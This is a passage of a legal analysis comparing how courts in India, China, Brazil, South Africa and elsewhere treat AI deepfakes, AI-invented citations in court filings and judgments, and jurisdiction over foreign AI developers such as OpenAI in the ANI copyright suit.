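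The risk that fake videos will affect AI models trained on them is real but hard to measure, since one fake among millions of videos may have no detectable effect. A court could order Google to exclude from the set it shares any video already found unlawful. That would be a modest and workable order, whereas requiring Google to screen every upload for unauthorised depictions of celebrities would be sweeping and impractical.

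In June 2026 the Bombay High Court gave the actor Preity Zinta permission to sue Google, Meta and several AI platforms over deepfakes and chatbots that imitate her, according to the OECD's *Bombay High Court Allows Preity Zinta to Sue Over AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2026).

### Whether Indian judges go too far

Critics object that these orders mostly protect famous people, give little reasoning and endanger satire. The Kapoor order supports all three complaints. Its annex lists 44 links for removal. Nineteen lead to shops, 15 to short YouTube videos and only two to pornography sites. One leads to an article of AI pictures showing Bollywood actors as "oversized people", which sounds like a joke. Another leads to a blog post from 2014, long before today's image generators. The order does not explain why any particular link is unlawful.

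Later judges have built on such orders. When Justice Chagla wrote that celebrities' right to protection was "now well-settled", he relied on an interim order made in Bombay the month before and on the Kapoor order, which he quoted at length. Justice Prathiba Singh had made the Kapoor order before the defendants could answer. Aishwarya Rai Bachchan's lawyers then cited it to the Delhi court. In this way, a rule can look settled even though few defendants have argued against it.

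Final judgments do not necessarily fill the gap. The Delhi court made Rajat Sharma's injunction permanent after the remaining defendants failed to file a defence. In November 2026, it also granted a permanent injunction to Amitabh Bachchan, Abhishek's father, in a suit he filed in 2022 (Jha, *Delhi High Court passes permanent injunction in Amitabh Bachchan's personality rights suit*). A contested trial against a company with good lawyers would clarify the law much more.

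Justice Prathiba Singh accepted that free speech protects news, genuine criticism and "parody that is authentic", but added that speech becomes illegal if it "crosses a line" and tarnishes its subject's personality. Good satire often tarnishes its target, so this test could prohibit the speech it is supposed to protect. Her order is also likely to discourage cartoonists, because it describes a picture of Gandhi holding a gun as something that some people might find satirical but society in general would find offensive.

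Two Delhi High Court orders from 2026 show why the line between deception and satire matters. In March the court barred "unauthorised meme-style content" about a well-known preacher (Sourav (2026), in *Delhi HC Grants Ex Parte Injunction to Protect Aniruddhacharya Ji Maharajs*). In October it protected Kangana Ranaut, an actor and sitting member of parliament for the governing party, against deepfakes and false quotes (Thapliyal (2026), in *Delhi High Court Protects Actor And BJP MP Kangana Ranaut's Personality Rights*). A fabricated quotation can mislead voters, and she has a good case against one that looks like a news report. But invented quotations are also common in political comedy, and a platform with a deadline to comply has little reason to work out whether a quotation is deceptive or comic.

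The Nandan order drew a more useful distinction. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva reports that the court considered the film monetised and misleading, and not parody or satire. The finding that it was misleading matters most, because it distinguishes the film from a clip that no reasonable viewer could take for real. Making money would be a poor reason on its own to silence satirists, since many of them earn money from advertising.

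Defenders of quick orders answer that a fake spreads within hours, and that a person shown in a sexual video cannot wait months for a trial. This is a strong argument for acting before hearing the defendant when a deepfake is sexual or used for fraud. In November 2026, for example, the Delhi High Court restrained sexually explicit AI content about the actor Kriti Sanon, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Delhi High Court Protects Kriti Sanon’s Personality Rights* (2026). Hearing first from the person who made that content would probably not have helped the judge.

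The argument is much weaker for merchandise. The Sanon order also covers unauthorised goods, but a court could hear a mug seller a week later and make her pay damages if she lost. Judges could grant the urgent part of an application immediately and leave the rest for a hearing with both sides. Justice Chagla did some of this in Bombay. He refused to order the tutorial videos taken down completely and instead told their makers to cut the references to Arijit Singh. He also froze two domain names containing Singh's name but postponed deciding who should own them, whereas Kapoor was allowed to take over three such domain names on the first day.

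The time limits are also hard to reconcile with the argument from speed. If Rajat Sharma complains to a platform at eight on a Friday evening, the platform has until eight on Monday morning to act. By then, most of the people who will ever see the clip may have seen it.

The Delhi High Court may be becoming more selective. *From Amitabh Bachchan to Janhvi Kapoor* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes a narrower and more nuanced approach in suits by the actors Janhvi Kapoor and Vivek Oberoi. The order for Kriti Sanon fits this to some extent, since it directed the removal of content flagged in her suit (Srivastava, *Delhi High Court protects personality rights of Kriti Sanon*). Courts are still granting orders, though. The same month, the Bombay High Court told e-commerce and social media companies to immediately stop the misuse of Ananya Panday's name, image and voice (Joshi, *Bombay High Court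 grants relief to Ananya Panday in personality rights suit*).

### The Indian rules that followed

The Indian government's rules on synthetic media took effect on 20 February 2026, more than two years after the Kapoor court order. They require labels on realistic AI-made audio, pictures and video. Platforms must also remove unlawful content within three hours of a court or government order, down from 36.

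The rules apply to everyone, so in principle they help a schoolteacher as much as a film star. But the three-hour deadline starts only once there is an order, and getting one from a High Court costs money. A label also does little for someone shown in a pornographic deepfake, who is humiliated even if every viewer knows the video is fake. Victims therefore still need court orders almost as much as before, though the rules mean those orders are carried out faster. The rules may also increase the pressure on platforms to remove content before reviewing it, since three hours leaves hardly any time to notice that an order wrongly covers a parody.

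### China's test of recognisability

Chinese judges had a better statute to work with, the Civil Code, which protects a person's portrait and extends similar protection to the voice. In the voice actor's case of April 2024, the difficult question was whether a machine-synthesised voice was still his.

The Beijing Internet Court asked whether people could recognise an actor from a synthetic version of his voice. According to a summary of the ruling in the National Law Review, a synthetic voice is recognisable if the general public, or the public in a relevant field, can connect it with a particular person through its timbre, intonation and style of pronunciation. The judges listened to the product and found it highly consistent with the actor's voice. It also helped his case that the software company had used only his recording to make it.

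The media company that had commissioned the recording argued that it had the right to license it. The court agreed that the company owned the copyright but held that the copyright did not include a right to let others clone the voice. An old contract that transfers "all rights in the recording" of an audiobook, advertisement or telephone menu therefore probably does not permit a clone. An AI company that buys such recordings needs the speaker's consent as well.

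The same court applied the test in a case about Li, who was well known in education and childcare. A video selling books on family education combined footage of his lectures with an AI imitation of his voice. The court thought his reputation made it easier for viewers to connect the voice with him. It held the bookseller liable together with the streamer who had posted the video, because the bookseller profited from the video, could review it and should have checked whether Li had agreed to it.

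This test protects ordinary people better than Bombay's because it does not require fame, but it may not protect them fully. If a fraudster clones a retired bus driver's voice to ask his daughter for money, she will recognise it at once, but the general public would not, so a strict judge could find that the voice fails the test. It would be more sensible for courts to ask whether the intended listeners would recognise him.

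The test also limits claims about training. A developer that blends thousands of speakers' voices into one that resembles none of them has probably not violated anyone's voice rights, even if nobody consented. The speakers might still have a claim over their personal data.

China's Supreme People's Court adopted much of this approach in its Opinions of September 2026. Using someone's name or likeness to make a recognisable avatar requires consent, and so does training a model on a person's voice to produce a recognisable imitation, according to Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination*. Surviving relatives can seek damages if an unauthorised likeness of a dead person harms that person's name, image or reputation. Consumers defrauded by a fake celebrity endorsement can seek punitive damages, whereas in India usually only the celebrity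 sues.

These points were probably easier to settle than the copyright questions the court left open, because few companies will publicly claim a right to clone people who have refused.

The Opinions also let a person ask for an urgent injunction if waiting could cause serious harm that is hard to repair. Xinhua gives the example of someone whose altered face appears in false sexual claims. This example is narrower than Indian practice, where an application about pornography can also cover merchandise such as key rings. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, said that consumers cannot all become experts at spotting deception and that the law must "step in promptly". Providers that ignore a victim's notice may also be liable under the notice rule for AI services.

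### An electoral court that writes its own rules

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court organises elections, judges disputes about them and issues binding regulations for each campaign. In February 2024 it used this last power to ban deepfakes. Resolution 23,732 forbids synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters a person's image or voice in order to harm or favour a candidate. Campaigns may use AI in other ways if they label it. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose their registration or, if already elected, their office.

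Brazil's ban on election deepfakes applies even if the person depicted consented, is dead or is fictional. Consent would defeat most claims in Delhi or Beijing, but it is irrelevant in Brazil because the rule protects voters, whom a deepfake can mislead even if the politician shown approves of it. A candidate therefore cannot use a clone of a popular former president, even with his family's permission.

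The Brazilian ban is an unusually strong judge-made rule. Indian judges have to wait for someone to sue, and China's Opinions only guide the reading of other laws, but the Brazilian court wrote a prohibition with penalties and then hears the cases under it. It could act before a campaign began, which solves much of the problem of speed. But judges of the same court also decide whether the ban is too broad. A comic video that mocks a candidate with a cloned voice could easily count as an attempt to harm the candidacy, so Brazilian satirists have at least as much reason to worry as Indian ones.

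South African and Kenyan courts have published few orders on deepfakes, although both have law they could apply. In *Grütter v Lombard* (2007), a case brought by a lawyer rather than a celebrity, South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal held that using a person's name without consent for commercial advantage can violate their rights. A Kenyan claimant could cite the Worldcoin ruling's strict view of consent, since making a deepfake generally involves processing images of someone's face.

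## Who answers for AI-written court filings

A court has much more power over the people who appear before it than over someone who posts a deepfake under a false name. It can reject documents, make people pay for the court time they waste and report lawyers to their regulator. Lawyers have long had a duty not to mislead courts, so when one cites cases that a chatbot made up, a judge can act without waiting for a new statute or stretching the meaning of an old one.

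### What the lawyers said in South Africa

In *Mavundla*, decided on 8 January 2025, a suspended mayor's lawyers asked Judge Elsja-Marie Bezuidenhout of the High Court in Pietermaritzburg for leave to appeal against her earlier ruling. She could not find one of the cases they cited in the law reports, so she had two researchers check the rest. Only two of the nine cases existed, and one of those had the wrong citation, according to GroundUp's *Lawyers in deep trouble for using AI to draft court papers*.

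The barrister said that a trainee had given her the references and that she had been too busy to read the cases. The trainee said she had found them in law journals, but she could not name the journals and denied using ChatGPT. The firm's owner told the judge that the court librarian wanted money for copies and that he was unwilling to pay it. He also suggested that the opposing barrister was equally to blame for not checking.

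Judge Bezuidenhout refused leave to appeal. She ordered the firm, not its client, to pay for two hearings, and sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates South African lawyers. She thought the firm had probably used AI, but she never established where the fake cases came from. She did not need to, because a lawyer who presents a case that does not exist breaches the duty to give an honest account of the law, whether a person or an AI invented the case.

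In *Northbound Processing (Pty) Ltd v South African Diamond and Precious Metals Regulator* (2025), Acting Judge Smit discovered while writing the judgment that lawyers for a gold-processing company had cited two non-existent cases on points that could have decided the matter. The company's junior barrister first said he had filed the wrong version of the written argument, and he sent another. The other side's attorney found two more incorrect citations in that version. When Smit asked whether AI had invented the cases, the barrister said that it appeared so. He had used Legal Genius, a subscription tool advertised as "exclusively trained on South African legal judgments and legislation".

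The senior barrister apologised and said he had given the document only a "sense-check". His junior pointed out that nobody had relied on the false cases in oral argument. Smit accepted that the lawyers had not meant to mislead the court, but held that written argument matters just as much as oral argument, since judges often rely on it more. The company still won an interim order for the release of its refining licence, and Smit referred its lawyers to the Legal Practice Council.

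### One duty in several countries

Smit adopted principles from *Ayinde*, an English High Court judgment then less than a month old. Under *Ayinde*, lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. If they do not, the court can criticise them publicly, make them pay costs, strike out the case, refer them to their regulator or the police, or start contempt proceedings. Public criticism alone will rarely be enough. The English court also expected regulators and senior lawyers to take practical steps to make sure everyone in the profession understands these duties.

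China's Supreme People's Court reached much the same position through general guidance. Zhao writes that its Opinions of September 2026 require anyone who prepares a court filing with AI to verify the laws and cases it cites, disclose the use of AI and remain responsible for the contents. In India, the Supreme Court held in July 2026 that an advocate who cites AI-generated judgments without verifying them commits misconduct. Assunção reports that a court in Brazil dismissed a case after a lawyer filed a petition with 43 invented precedents, and that the lawyer faced a disciplinary inquiry.

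Courts have already seen many filings that contain material invented by AI. The legal profession is the largest category in Assunção's AI on Trial dataset. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of cases involving invented material, which held 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin finds the cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

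Charlotin says he generally includes a case in *AI Hallucination Cases* only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, so his count misses fakes that nobody noticed. The count is also more informative about the United States than about the countries discussed here, partly because American court records are easier to search. In October 2026 the software vendor Vaquill AI found that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases then listed were American.

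### Whether to say that AI helped

The Chinese duty to disclose goes further than the English, South African and Indian rulings. The principles Smit took from *Ayinde* require lawyers to check their research but do not require them to disclose how they did it, and the Indian ruling also concerns checking. South Africa's legislation and professional code for lawyers do not mention AI, according to *The Changing Legal Landscape* (2026), a bulletin from the Law Society of South Africa (LSSA).

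Disclosure could help a busy judge decide which filings to check first, but it becomes less informative as more lawyers use AI and more filings carry the same notice. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms over the summer had used AI on the job, up from 80% a year earlier. The lawyers most likely to deceive a court are also the least likely to disclose that they used AI.

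A disclosure rule also requires courts to decide what counts as using AI, such as whether it includes asking a chatbot to shorten a paragraph or using a search engine that summarises its results. A duty to verify avoids this question. Judge Bezuidenhout could punish false citations without knowing which tool the trainee had used, but a judge enforcing a disclosure rule would have to find out. A duty to verify mostly deals with the problem of invented cases. Disclosure is easier to justify for evidence, such as a photograph that software has sharpened, because the other side cannot look up the original as it could a cited case.

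### How harshly to punish

Courts disagree more about sanctions. The Brazilian court's dismissal hurt the client as well as the lawyer, whereas in the South African case, *Northbound*, the client won and only the lawyers faced an investigation. The South African approach is fairer to a client who had no way of knowing that the citations were false. Dismissal makes more sense when the invented cases were the claim's only support.

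Brazil's Superior Electoral Court fined a lawyer 2,604 reais in April 2023 for filing a "fable" co-written with ChatGPT, according to Charlotin. But the lawyer was also trying to intervene in a type of case that does not allow it, so the fine was not only for using AI. China's heaviest penalties are for deliberate wrongdoing, which is much worse than failing to check a reference. Zhao lists fines, detention and criminal liability for people who use AI to fabricate evidence or bring false lawsuits.

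How lawyers respond once a mistake is found can matter as much as the mistake itself. India's Supreme Court describes an English case from 2026, *Cork v Smith*, in which a junior lawyer at the firm Pinsent Masons accepted a statutory quotation that the firm's AI program had made up. When the High Court asked about it, the firm sent a misleading explanation, which the software had also helped to write. The judge publicly criticised the firm but did not start contempt proceedings, because he found no deliberate dishonesty. The firm reported itself to its regulator.

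Hicks notes that most of the people in Charlotin's database are self-represented litigants rather than lawyers. The pattern is similar in the United Kingdom. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) provisionally classes 64% of its 100 entries as involving self-represented litigants and 18% as involving lawyers or law firms. The list includes suspected and disputed cases, and Lee warns that it does not show which group makes more mistakes.

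Regulators have no power over litigants who represent themselves, and these litigants find it harder to meet the duty to verify. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer has good reason to ask a chatbot for help and may not know how to look up a judgment. England's Court of Appeal was lenient with a mother who had cited non-existent cases in a family dispute, accepting that she had not intended to mislead, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *London court absolves mother after AI use* (2025).

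In January 2026, the Bombay High Court ordered a litigant to pay 50,000 rupees over a filing with obvious signs of AI, including repetitive formatting and tick marks. The example comes from *Why India's courts may have just handed legal tech its defining moment* by Bhosale, whose company sells legal AI. Such an order can be justified even against someone who acted in good faith, because the opponent may have paid a lawyer to search for cases that never existed. But this justifies only compensation for the wasted work, not a larger sum meant to deter others.

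### When the judge relies on the invented case

Judges in India have made the same mistake. In August 2025 a trial judge in Andhra Pradesh rejected a party's objections in a property dispute, citing four Supreme Court judgments that did not exist. The state's High Court responded in January 2026 with what it called "a word of caution", according to Bhosale.

India's Supreme Court was stricter in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026), where on 27 February it treated reliance on fake judgments as misconduct and not merely a legal error, according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing “AI-Generated Fake Judgments”, Terms It Misconduct* (2026). Verdictum (2026) reports that the Court also stopped the trial court from acting on a court-appointed commissioner's report while the appeal was pending, and asked the government's senior lawyers and the Bar Council of India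 to respond.

The same two judges went further on 2 July in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). An insolvency tribunal had ruled for the bank and cited six precedents. Three did not exist, and the other three were real cases with invented paragraphs. The bank said its lawyers had cited none of the six and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. An appeal tribunal then repeated the list without noticing the errors.

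The Supreme Court set aside both rulings. It held that a judgment that relies on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the precedents made no difference to the outcome. This rule is easy to apply, because nobody has to guess what influenced the judge. But the bank lost an order it had held since August 2024, although it had done nothing wrong and the appeal tribunal had also relied on the wording of the guarantee. The Supreme Court tried to limit the harm by asking for a new decision within two weeks, if possible, and preserving the existing position until then. The rule also gives every losing party a reason to search the judgment for a false citation.

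South African judges faced a similar problem four weeks later in *FJL v TGO* (2026). A divorced father wanted to move his two children to a cheaper school, and an acting judge had ordered that they stay at their current school while he appealed. The father's lawyers found 11 errors in that judgment, including a citation to a case that did not exist. Justice Wright and one colleague upheld the order because it was right for the children, and declined to discuss AI.

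Justice Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately about the errors. LSSA reports that she considered the Indian ruling but did not follow it. She decided the appeal on its merits and referred the acting judge's conduct to the Legal Practice Council. She did not find that he had used AI, because he had not had a chance to respond. According to City Lawyer Magazine, she added that if a machine had made the decision, she would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to be heard by a court.

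The South African approach is better when the order is sound and a rehearing would harm someone, as one might have harmed these children in the middle of a school year. But the case is a weak test of the Indian rule, because lawyers for both parents agreed that the errors did not make the order void.

South Africa's Labour Court has also intervened without adopting the Indian rule. In *Molawa*, it halted a disciplinary hearing against three municipal employees after the chairperson cited four authorities, two of them fictitious. Hugo and Poshodi (2026), in *Ghost authorities*, report that the judge thought it made no difference whether an AI tool or the chairperson had produced the errors. In October 2026 the same court called a labour commissioner's ruling a "nullity" because insolvency protection barred the proceedings, not because the commissioner had relied on a non-existent judgment,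 according to Broughton (2026), in *South Africa*.

### Where judges still want written rules

Punishing a false citation is easier than deciding how judges may use AI. Mawson (2026), in *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*, mentions a South African judge who used ChatGPT to reconcile car payments. No invented case was involved, and the duty not to mislead a court does not settle whether a judge may do this. South Africa's judges discussed a draft AI policy at their conference in July 2026, but it was still unfinished in October, and the law society was still working on guidelines for lawyers.

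In *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, India's Supreme Court wrote that court orders could not resolve how the legal system should control AI, and that this needed public policy and enforceable regulations. It added that regulations were already under discussion, but did not describe their contents or say who would issue them. The court also directed the Bar Council of India to set up a committee, write a guiding principle on invented precedents and specify the disciplinary action for breaking it.

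### No duty on the developer

Courts have borrowed from one another unusually quickly on this issue. Smit used *Ayinde* within weeks, Justice Opperman examined an Indian judgment that was 29 days old, and the Indian judges had themselves discussed an English case. This shows that courts in different countries can agree without a treaty or an AI statute when the duty is old and the breach is obvious. Anyone with access to the law reports can check whether a case exists, and no lawyer argues that citing an invented one is acceptable. Agreement about false citations is a poor guide to what courts will do about training AI models, because whether training counts as "private use" is a much harder question and the developer holds most of the evidence.

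The agreement also leaves out the companies whose systems invent the cases. India's Supreme Court compared fake precedents to methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, but left the cause of hallucinations to "engineers and scientists". Smit recorded what Legal Genius claimed about its training but referred only the lawyers. A lawyer in that position might sue the seller for falsely describing its product. The seller would have a strong argument that the lawyer had a professional duty to check the cases and would have avoided the trouble by doing so.

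Developers may be reducing the problem even though no law requires them to. Robert reports that cases in Charlotin's database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. Later additions could raise the most recent figures, and lawyers may also have become more careful after seeing others punished. A model that stops inventing cases can still misread a real one, and a judge will find that mistake harder to spot than a citation to a case that doesn't exist.

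## Whether a national court can reach a developer abroad

A judge has direct power over a lawyer who cites a fake case generated by an AI model, but the company that developed the model is often in another country. Anyone who sues a developer abroad faces three obstacles. The court must have jurisdiction over the company, meaning the power to hear a case against it. The territorial scope of the law the claimant relies on must also extend to what the company did outside the country. If the company loses and refuses to comply, the claimant must find a court willing to enforce the judgment where the company has assets.

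A court may have jurisdiction over a foreign developer and still find that national law does not cover what the developer did abroad. For example, a Delhi judge may have jurisdiction over OpenAI because it does business in Delhi, but decide that India's Copyright Act does not cover a copy made in Texas.

### Why the Delhi court could hear the case

According to CMS, OpenAI said in its written defence to ANI's suit that it did not operate the ChatGPT service and neither owned nor leased the servers that store the training data. It also argued that ANI had combined several claims, some of which the court's commercial division had no power to hear. OpenAI later pointed out that ChatGPT's terms of use send users' disputes to the courts of San Francisco, according to an analysis of the judgment by the Indian law firm Remfry & Sagar (2026).

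Justice Amit Bansal provisionally held that he could hear the case. Section 62(2) of the Copyright Act lets a copyright owner sue where the owner does business, and ANI has its registered office in Delhi. He also relied on the general code of civil procedure, which lets a claimant sue where part of the dispute arose. OpenAI marketed ChatGPT across India, and ChatGPT gave the disputed answers to users there.

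The objection based on the terms of use was weak, at least against the training claim. People accept those terms by using ChatGPT, but ANI's claim concerned articles on its own website and did not depend on whether anyone at ANI had used the chatbot.

Under Section 62(2), a novelist in Kochi can sue at home without first working out where a developer keeps its servers. But the section only determines where she can sue, not whether Indian law forbids what the developer did in another country.

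### A chain that begins in India

OpenAI argued that the training claim should fail even if the court could hear the claim about ChatGPT's answers, because all the training had taken place on servers outside India. Justice Bansal disagreed. He described training as a series of steps that began when OpenAI accessed ANI's articles from India and sent them abroad, with storage on American servers only the "terminal step". In his view, nothing in the Copyright Act required him to look at that step alone.

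He relied on two earlier Delhi cases, according to AZB & Partners' *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026). In *Blueberry Books v. Google India* (2016), two judges had rejected a similar defence. *Neetu Singh v. Telegram* (2022) supported his concern that infringers could escape Indian law by putting their servers abroad. He also refused to separate the training claim from the output claim, because ANI's complaint about ChatGPT's answers assumed that OpenAI had trained on its articles, and users had received those answers in India.

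Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends. LiveLaw's *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* reads it as letting an Indian court reach conduct that took place largely abroad, provided some step in that conduct is connected to India. Intepat reads it more cautiously, because Justice Bansal held only that he could not say "at this stage" that the training claim applied the Act outside India. AZB & Partners likewise thinks the trial judge may still decide that the Act does not govern every part of training abroad. The cautious reading better fits what a court can decide in an interim ruling.

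The Telegram case is also a weaker comparison than it appears. Neetu Singh, a teacher, complained that people were sharing her course materials on Telegram channels, and she sought their identities. Her students and her market were in India, and Telegram's servers were the main foreign element. OpenAI is an American company that trained its models outside India, so it did not have to move anything to avoid Indian law. A rule against using foreign servers to evade Indian law therefore fits OpenAI less well than it fits a pirate who rents a server in Singapore.

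Justice Bansal joined the two claims because the answers supposedly depended on the training, but he later found that ChatGPT had probably retrieved the articles from the web when ANI typed its questions. If so, the answers ANI collected in India are weak evidence about the earlier training. A judge can reasonably take the claimant's allegations as they stand when deciding whether to hear a case, but at trial ANI will need evidence that connects OpenAI's training with something that happened in India.

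### OpenAI's appeal

On 21 November 2026 OpenAI asked the appeal judges to overturn this part of the ruling. It argued that merely accessing content does not breach copyright and that the training took place "entirely outside the territory of India", according to Reuters' *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI* (2026). ANI answered that training starts when OpenAI takes articles from ANI's website in India, and that Indian law therefore applies. Reuters owns 26% of ANI but says it has no part in the agency's business practices or operations.

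OpenAI has the stronger argument about access. The Copyright Act gives an owner control over reproducing and storing a work, and reading a public web page does neither. Justice Bansal treated storage as the act that engaged ANI's rights. If the only restricted act took place in the United States, calling it the last step in a process does not make the earlier steps infringements.

ANI's best reply is that the copying happened in steps. Software requests a page, receives it and saves it, and a court could treat these steps as one act of reproduction that crosses a border. That would place part of the act in India without making it unlawful to read a website. But ANI would have to prove where each step happened, and the result could depend on incidental technical details.

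Suppose an Indian newspaper rents web servers in Virginia, and a developer's software in Texas copies its articles from there. The journalists, the subjects and most of the readers are in India, but the developer's copies travel only from Virginia to Texas. Unlike a newspaper with servers in Mumbai, this one could not rely on a chain of transmission from India to the developer. The developer might also have taken the articles from a customer's website in London or from an archive of the web. It would be odd if an author's protection depended on which company hosted her publisher's website.

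A court could avoid that result by asking where the publisher and its market are, but that test would be further removed from copying, the act the statute regulates. It would also bring Indian law closer to protecting Indian works wherever they are copied, even though Justice Bansal accepted that the Act does not apply outside India.

ANI had already appealed against the refusal of an injunction, and Justices Avneesh Jhingan and Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora listed the appeal for 5 December 2026, according to Business Standard. The judges who decide OpenAI's challenge could hold that the question of territory needs evidence and send it to trial, without choosing between the two sides' arguments. That would let ANI's training claim continue without approving the idea of a chain.

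### What Ontario and London add

The Canadian news publishers' suit against OpenAI has also survived a challenge to jurisdiction in the Ontario courts, as Geist notes. Canadian courts look for a real and substantial connection between the dispute and the province. In *Club Resorts v. Van Breda* (2012), a case about injuries at Cuban resorts, Canada's Supreme Court listed facts that normally establish one, such as the defendant carrying on business in the province. A website that people there can open is not enough on its own. This test is harder for a claimant to meet than section 62(2), because the claimant's own address is not one of those facts.

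The publishers still have to show that Canada's Copyright Act covers the training. A 2004 Supreme Court of Canada decision about royalties for music on the internet may help them. The court held that a transmission between Canada and another country can be "both here and there", so Canadian copyright law may apply to it. An Ontario judge could use this to reach much the same result as Justice Bansal without relying on his ruling. But the 2004 case concerned communicating music to the public, which involves a sender in one place and a listener in another, while making a copy on a server is easier to locate in one country.

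In Delhi, OpenAI cited *Getty Images v. Stability AI* because Getty had dropped its training claim in London. The withdrawal is thin support, since it meant Mrs Justice Joanna Smith never ruled on whether British law might reach training abroad. In December 2023, she had let the claim go forward because the evidence about where Stability trained its model conflicted.

Getty's decision shows that experienced copyright lawyers thought they had to prove training took place in Britain. When they found none there, they did not rely on access to a British website instead. The British rule on importing infringing copies did not help Getty either. A publisher in another country that faces the same obstacle has more reason to argue that the copying itself crossed the border.

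Collecting data in person raises fewer jurisdictional problems than copying Kenyan websites, which a developer can do without anyone in Kenya. Worldcoin needed devices, local agents and willing participants in Kenya to scan irises there, so Justice Aburili did not have to extend Kenyan law to conduct on a foreign server.

### Orders that apply worldwide

Once a court has power over a company, it may order the company to act in other countries too. The best-known example is *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc.* (2017). Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused a former distributor of selling copies of its product. The distributor left the province and kept selling online in breach of court orders. Google removed more than 300 of the distributor's web pages from google.ca search results, but buyers could still find the goods through Google's other sites.

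A court in British Columbia therefore ordered Google to remove the distributor's websites from its results everywhere, and Canada's Supreme Court upheld the order by seven votes to two. The majority thought an order limited to Canada would not work, since most of the distributor's sales were outside the country. It also said Google could ask for the order to be changed if obeying it would break another country's law. The case suited a worldwide order unusually well, because few countries would defend the sale of goods made with stolen secrets.

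In *Swami Ramdev v. Facebook* (2019), the Delhi High Court issued a worldwide order about speech, a subject on which countries disagree much more. Online videos repeated allegations from a book about Ramdev, a yoga teacher and businessman. The platforms offered to block the videos for users in India. Justice Prathiba Singh, who later decided Anil Kapoor's case, ordered them to remove videos worldwide if they were uploaded from India, and to block those uploaded from abroad only in India. Facebook appealed.

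Her distinction resembles Justice Bansal's reasoning, since both judges looked for an act in India and followed its effects abroad. But the earlier order has a firmer link with India, because uploading a video is itself the publication that Ramdev complained about, while opening ANI's website only prepares for the copying.

A court order to change an AI model is hard to limit to one country, because a developer usually serves many countries with the same model. If a judge orders the developer to retrain the model without a publisher's articles, users everywhere will get the changed model, even if the judge mentions only her own country. A chatbot can instead have a filter for one country, just as a search engine can show different results in Toronto and Paris. Judges therefore have good reason to consider a local filter or damages first, particularly where other countries allow the training.

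### When the company refuses to obey

After losing in *Equustek*, Google asked a federal court in California to declare the Canadian order unenforceable in the United States. Equustek did not defend the case. The court ruled for Google in November 2017 because section 230 of an American communications statute protects online services from liability for what other people publish.

Google then asked the court in British Columbia to lift the order, but in 2018 the court refused because the American court had not found that obeying it would break American law. Google was free to leave the websites out of its results, and it still faced punishment in Canada if it put them back. A foreign ruling can therefore stop a claimant from enforcing an order abroad, but the company may still have to obey the order in the country that issued it.

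Section 230 would probably help an AI developer less, because it protects services that carry other people's words, and a chatbot composes its own answers. It also does not cover intellectual property claims. A separate 2010 statute, however, bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protects speech at least as well as American law does, or the claimant would have won under American law too. Someone who wins damages in Nairobi over a chatbot's false accusation may therefore have great trouble collecting them in San Francisco.

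Copyright owners who win money have a better chance, but an American judge can refuse to enforce a foreign judgment that offends local public policy. OpenAI would presumably argue that an award for training punishes something American law allows. Remfry & Sagar quotes a 2025 American ruling, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which the court called training language models on copyrighted works "quintessentially transformative". That argument would not settle the matter, because countries often enforce judgments based on laws they do not share. There is also no treaty to rely on. The 2019 Hague convention on enforcing foreign judgments excludes defamation, privacy and intellectual property, the subjects of most disputes over AI.

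A claimant who can collect a judgment at home does not have to enforce it abroad. A court can usually seize money that a company holds in the country or that local customers owe it. India is one of OpenAI's largest markets by number of users, but many of them pay nothing, so the number of users is a poor guide to how much money an Indian court could reach.

### If OpenAI wins, and if ANI does

If OpenAI wins its appeal, a developer could choose the law that governs its training by choosing where to train. It could copy Indian books in Singapore, where the law permits copying for computer analysis, and then sell the model in India. Reuters notes that local publishers might have no way to challenge offshore training in Indian courts. An Indian developer could rent the same servers, since OpenAI's argument depends on where the copying happens, not where a company is based. Only developers that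 could not afford to move their training, or had not considered it, would have to follow Indian rules.

A publisher that could afford the case could sue in the country where the training took place, under that country's law. It could also sue in India over answers that reproduce its articles. But it would have no claim in India if its work was used to train the model but did not reappear in the answers.

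If ANI wins, a single round of training could fall under dozens of national laws. How serious this would be depends on which link with India the judges consider essential. If that link is the source of the articles, each work would mostly fall under the law of the country it came from. A developer could then sort its material by origin, license what it needed to, and leave out the rest. This would be expensive, and syndicated news would be hard to sort because the same story appears on websites in many countries. But a company that already filters trillions of words could attempt it.

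If the location of users is enough, developers face a much heavier burden. Training on an Indian article might then have to comply with the law of every country where people use the chatbot, and the strictest country's law could determine what the model learns for users everywhere. Justice Bansal relied on both links and did not say whether either would be enough alone. The difference hardly matters for ANI, which has its business in India and found the disputed answers there, but it would matter a great deal to an American newspaper that wanted to sue OpenAI in Delhi because Indians use ChatGPT.

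## Whether rulings change what developers do

Judges outside the United States and the European Union have rarely ordered a frontier developer to change an AI model, so there is little evidence of whether developers would obey. The best-documented product changes followed government blocks, not court rulings. The table lists the main remedies, including one order against a company that is not a frontier developer.

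| Remedy | What courts have done | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | A São Paulo court ordered X to pay a woman over Grok images | Not publicly known |
| Injunction | The Delhi High Court refused one against OpenAI | OpenAI blocked ANI's website itself |
| Deletion of data | A Kenyan court ordered it against Worldcoin's operator | Deleted the data |
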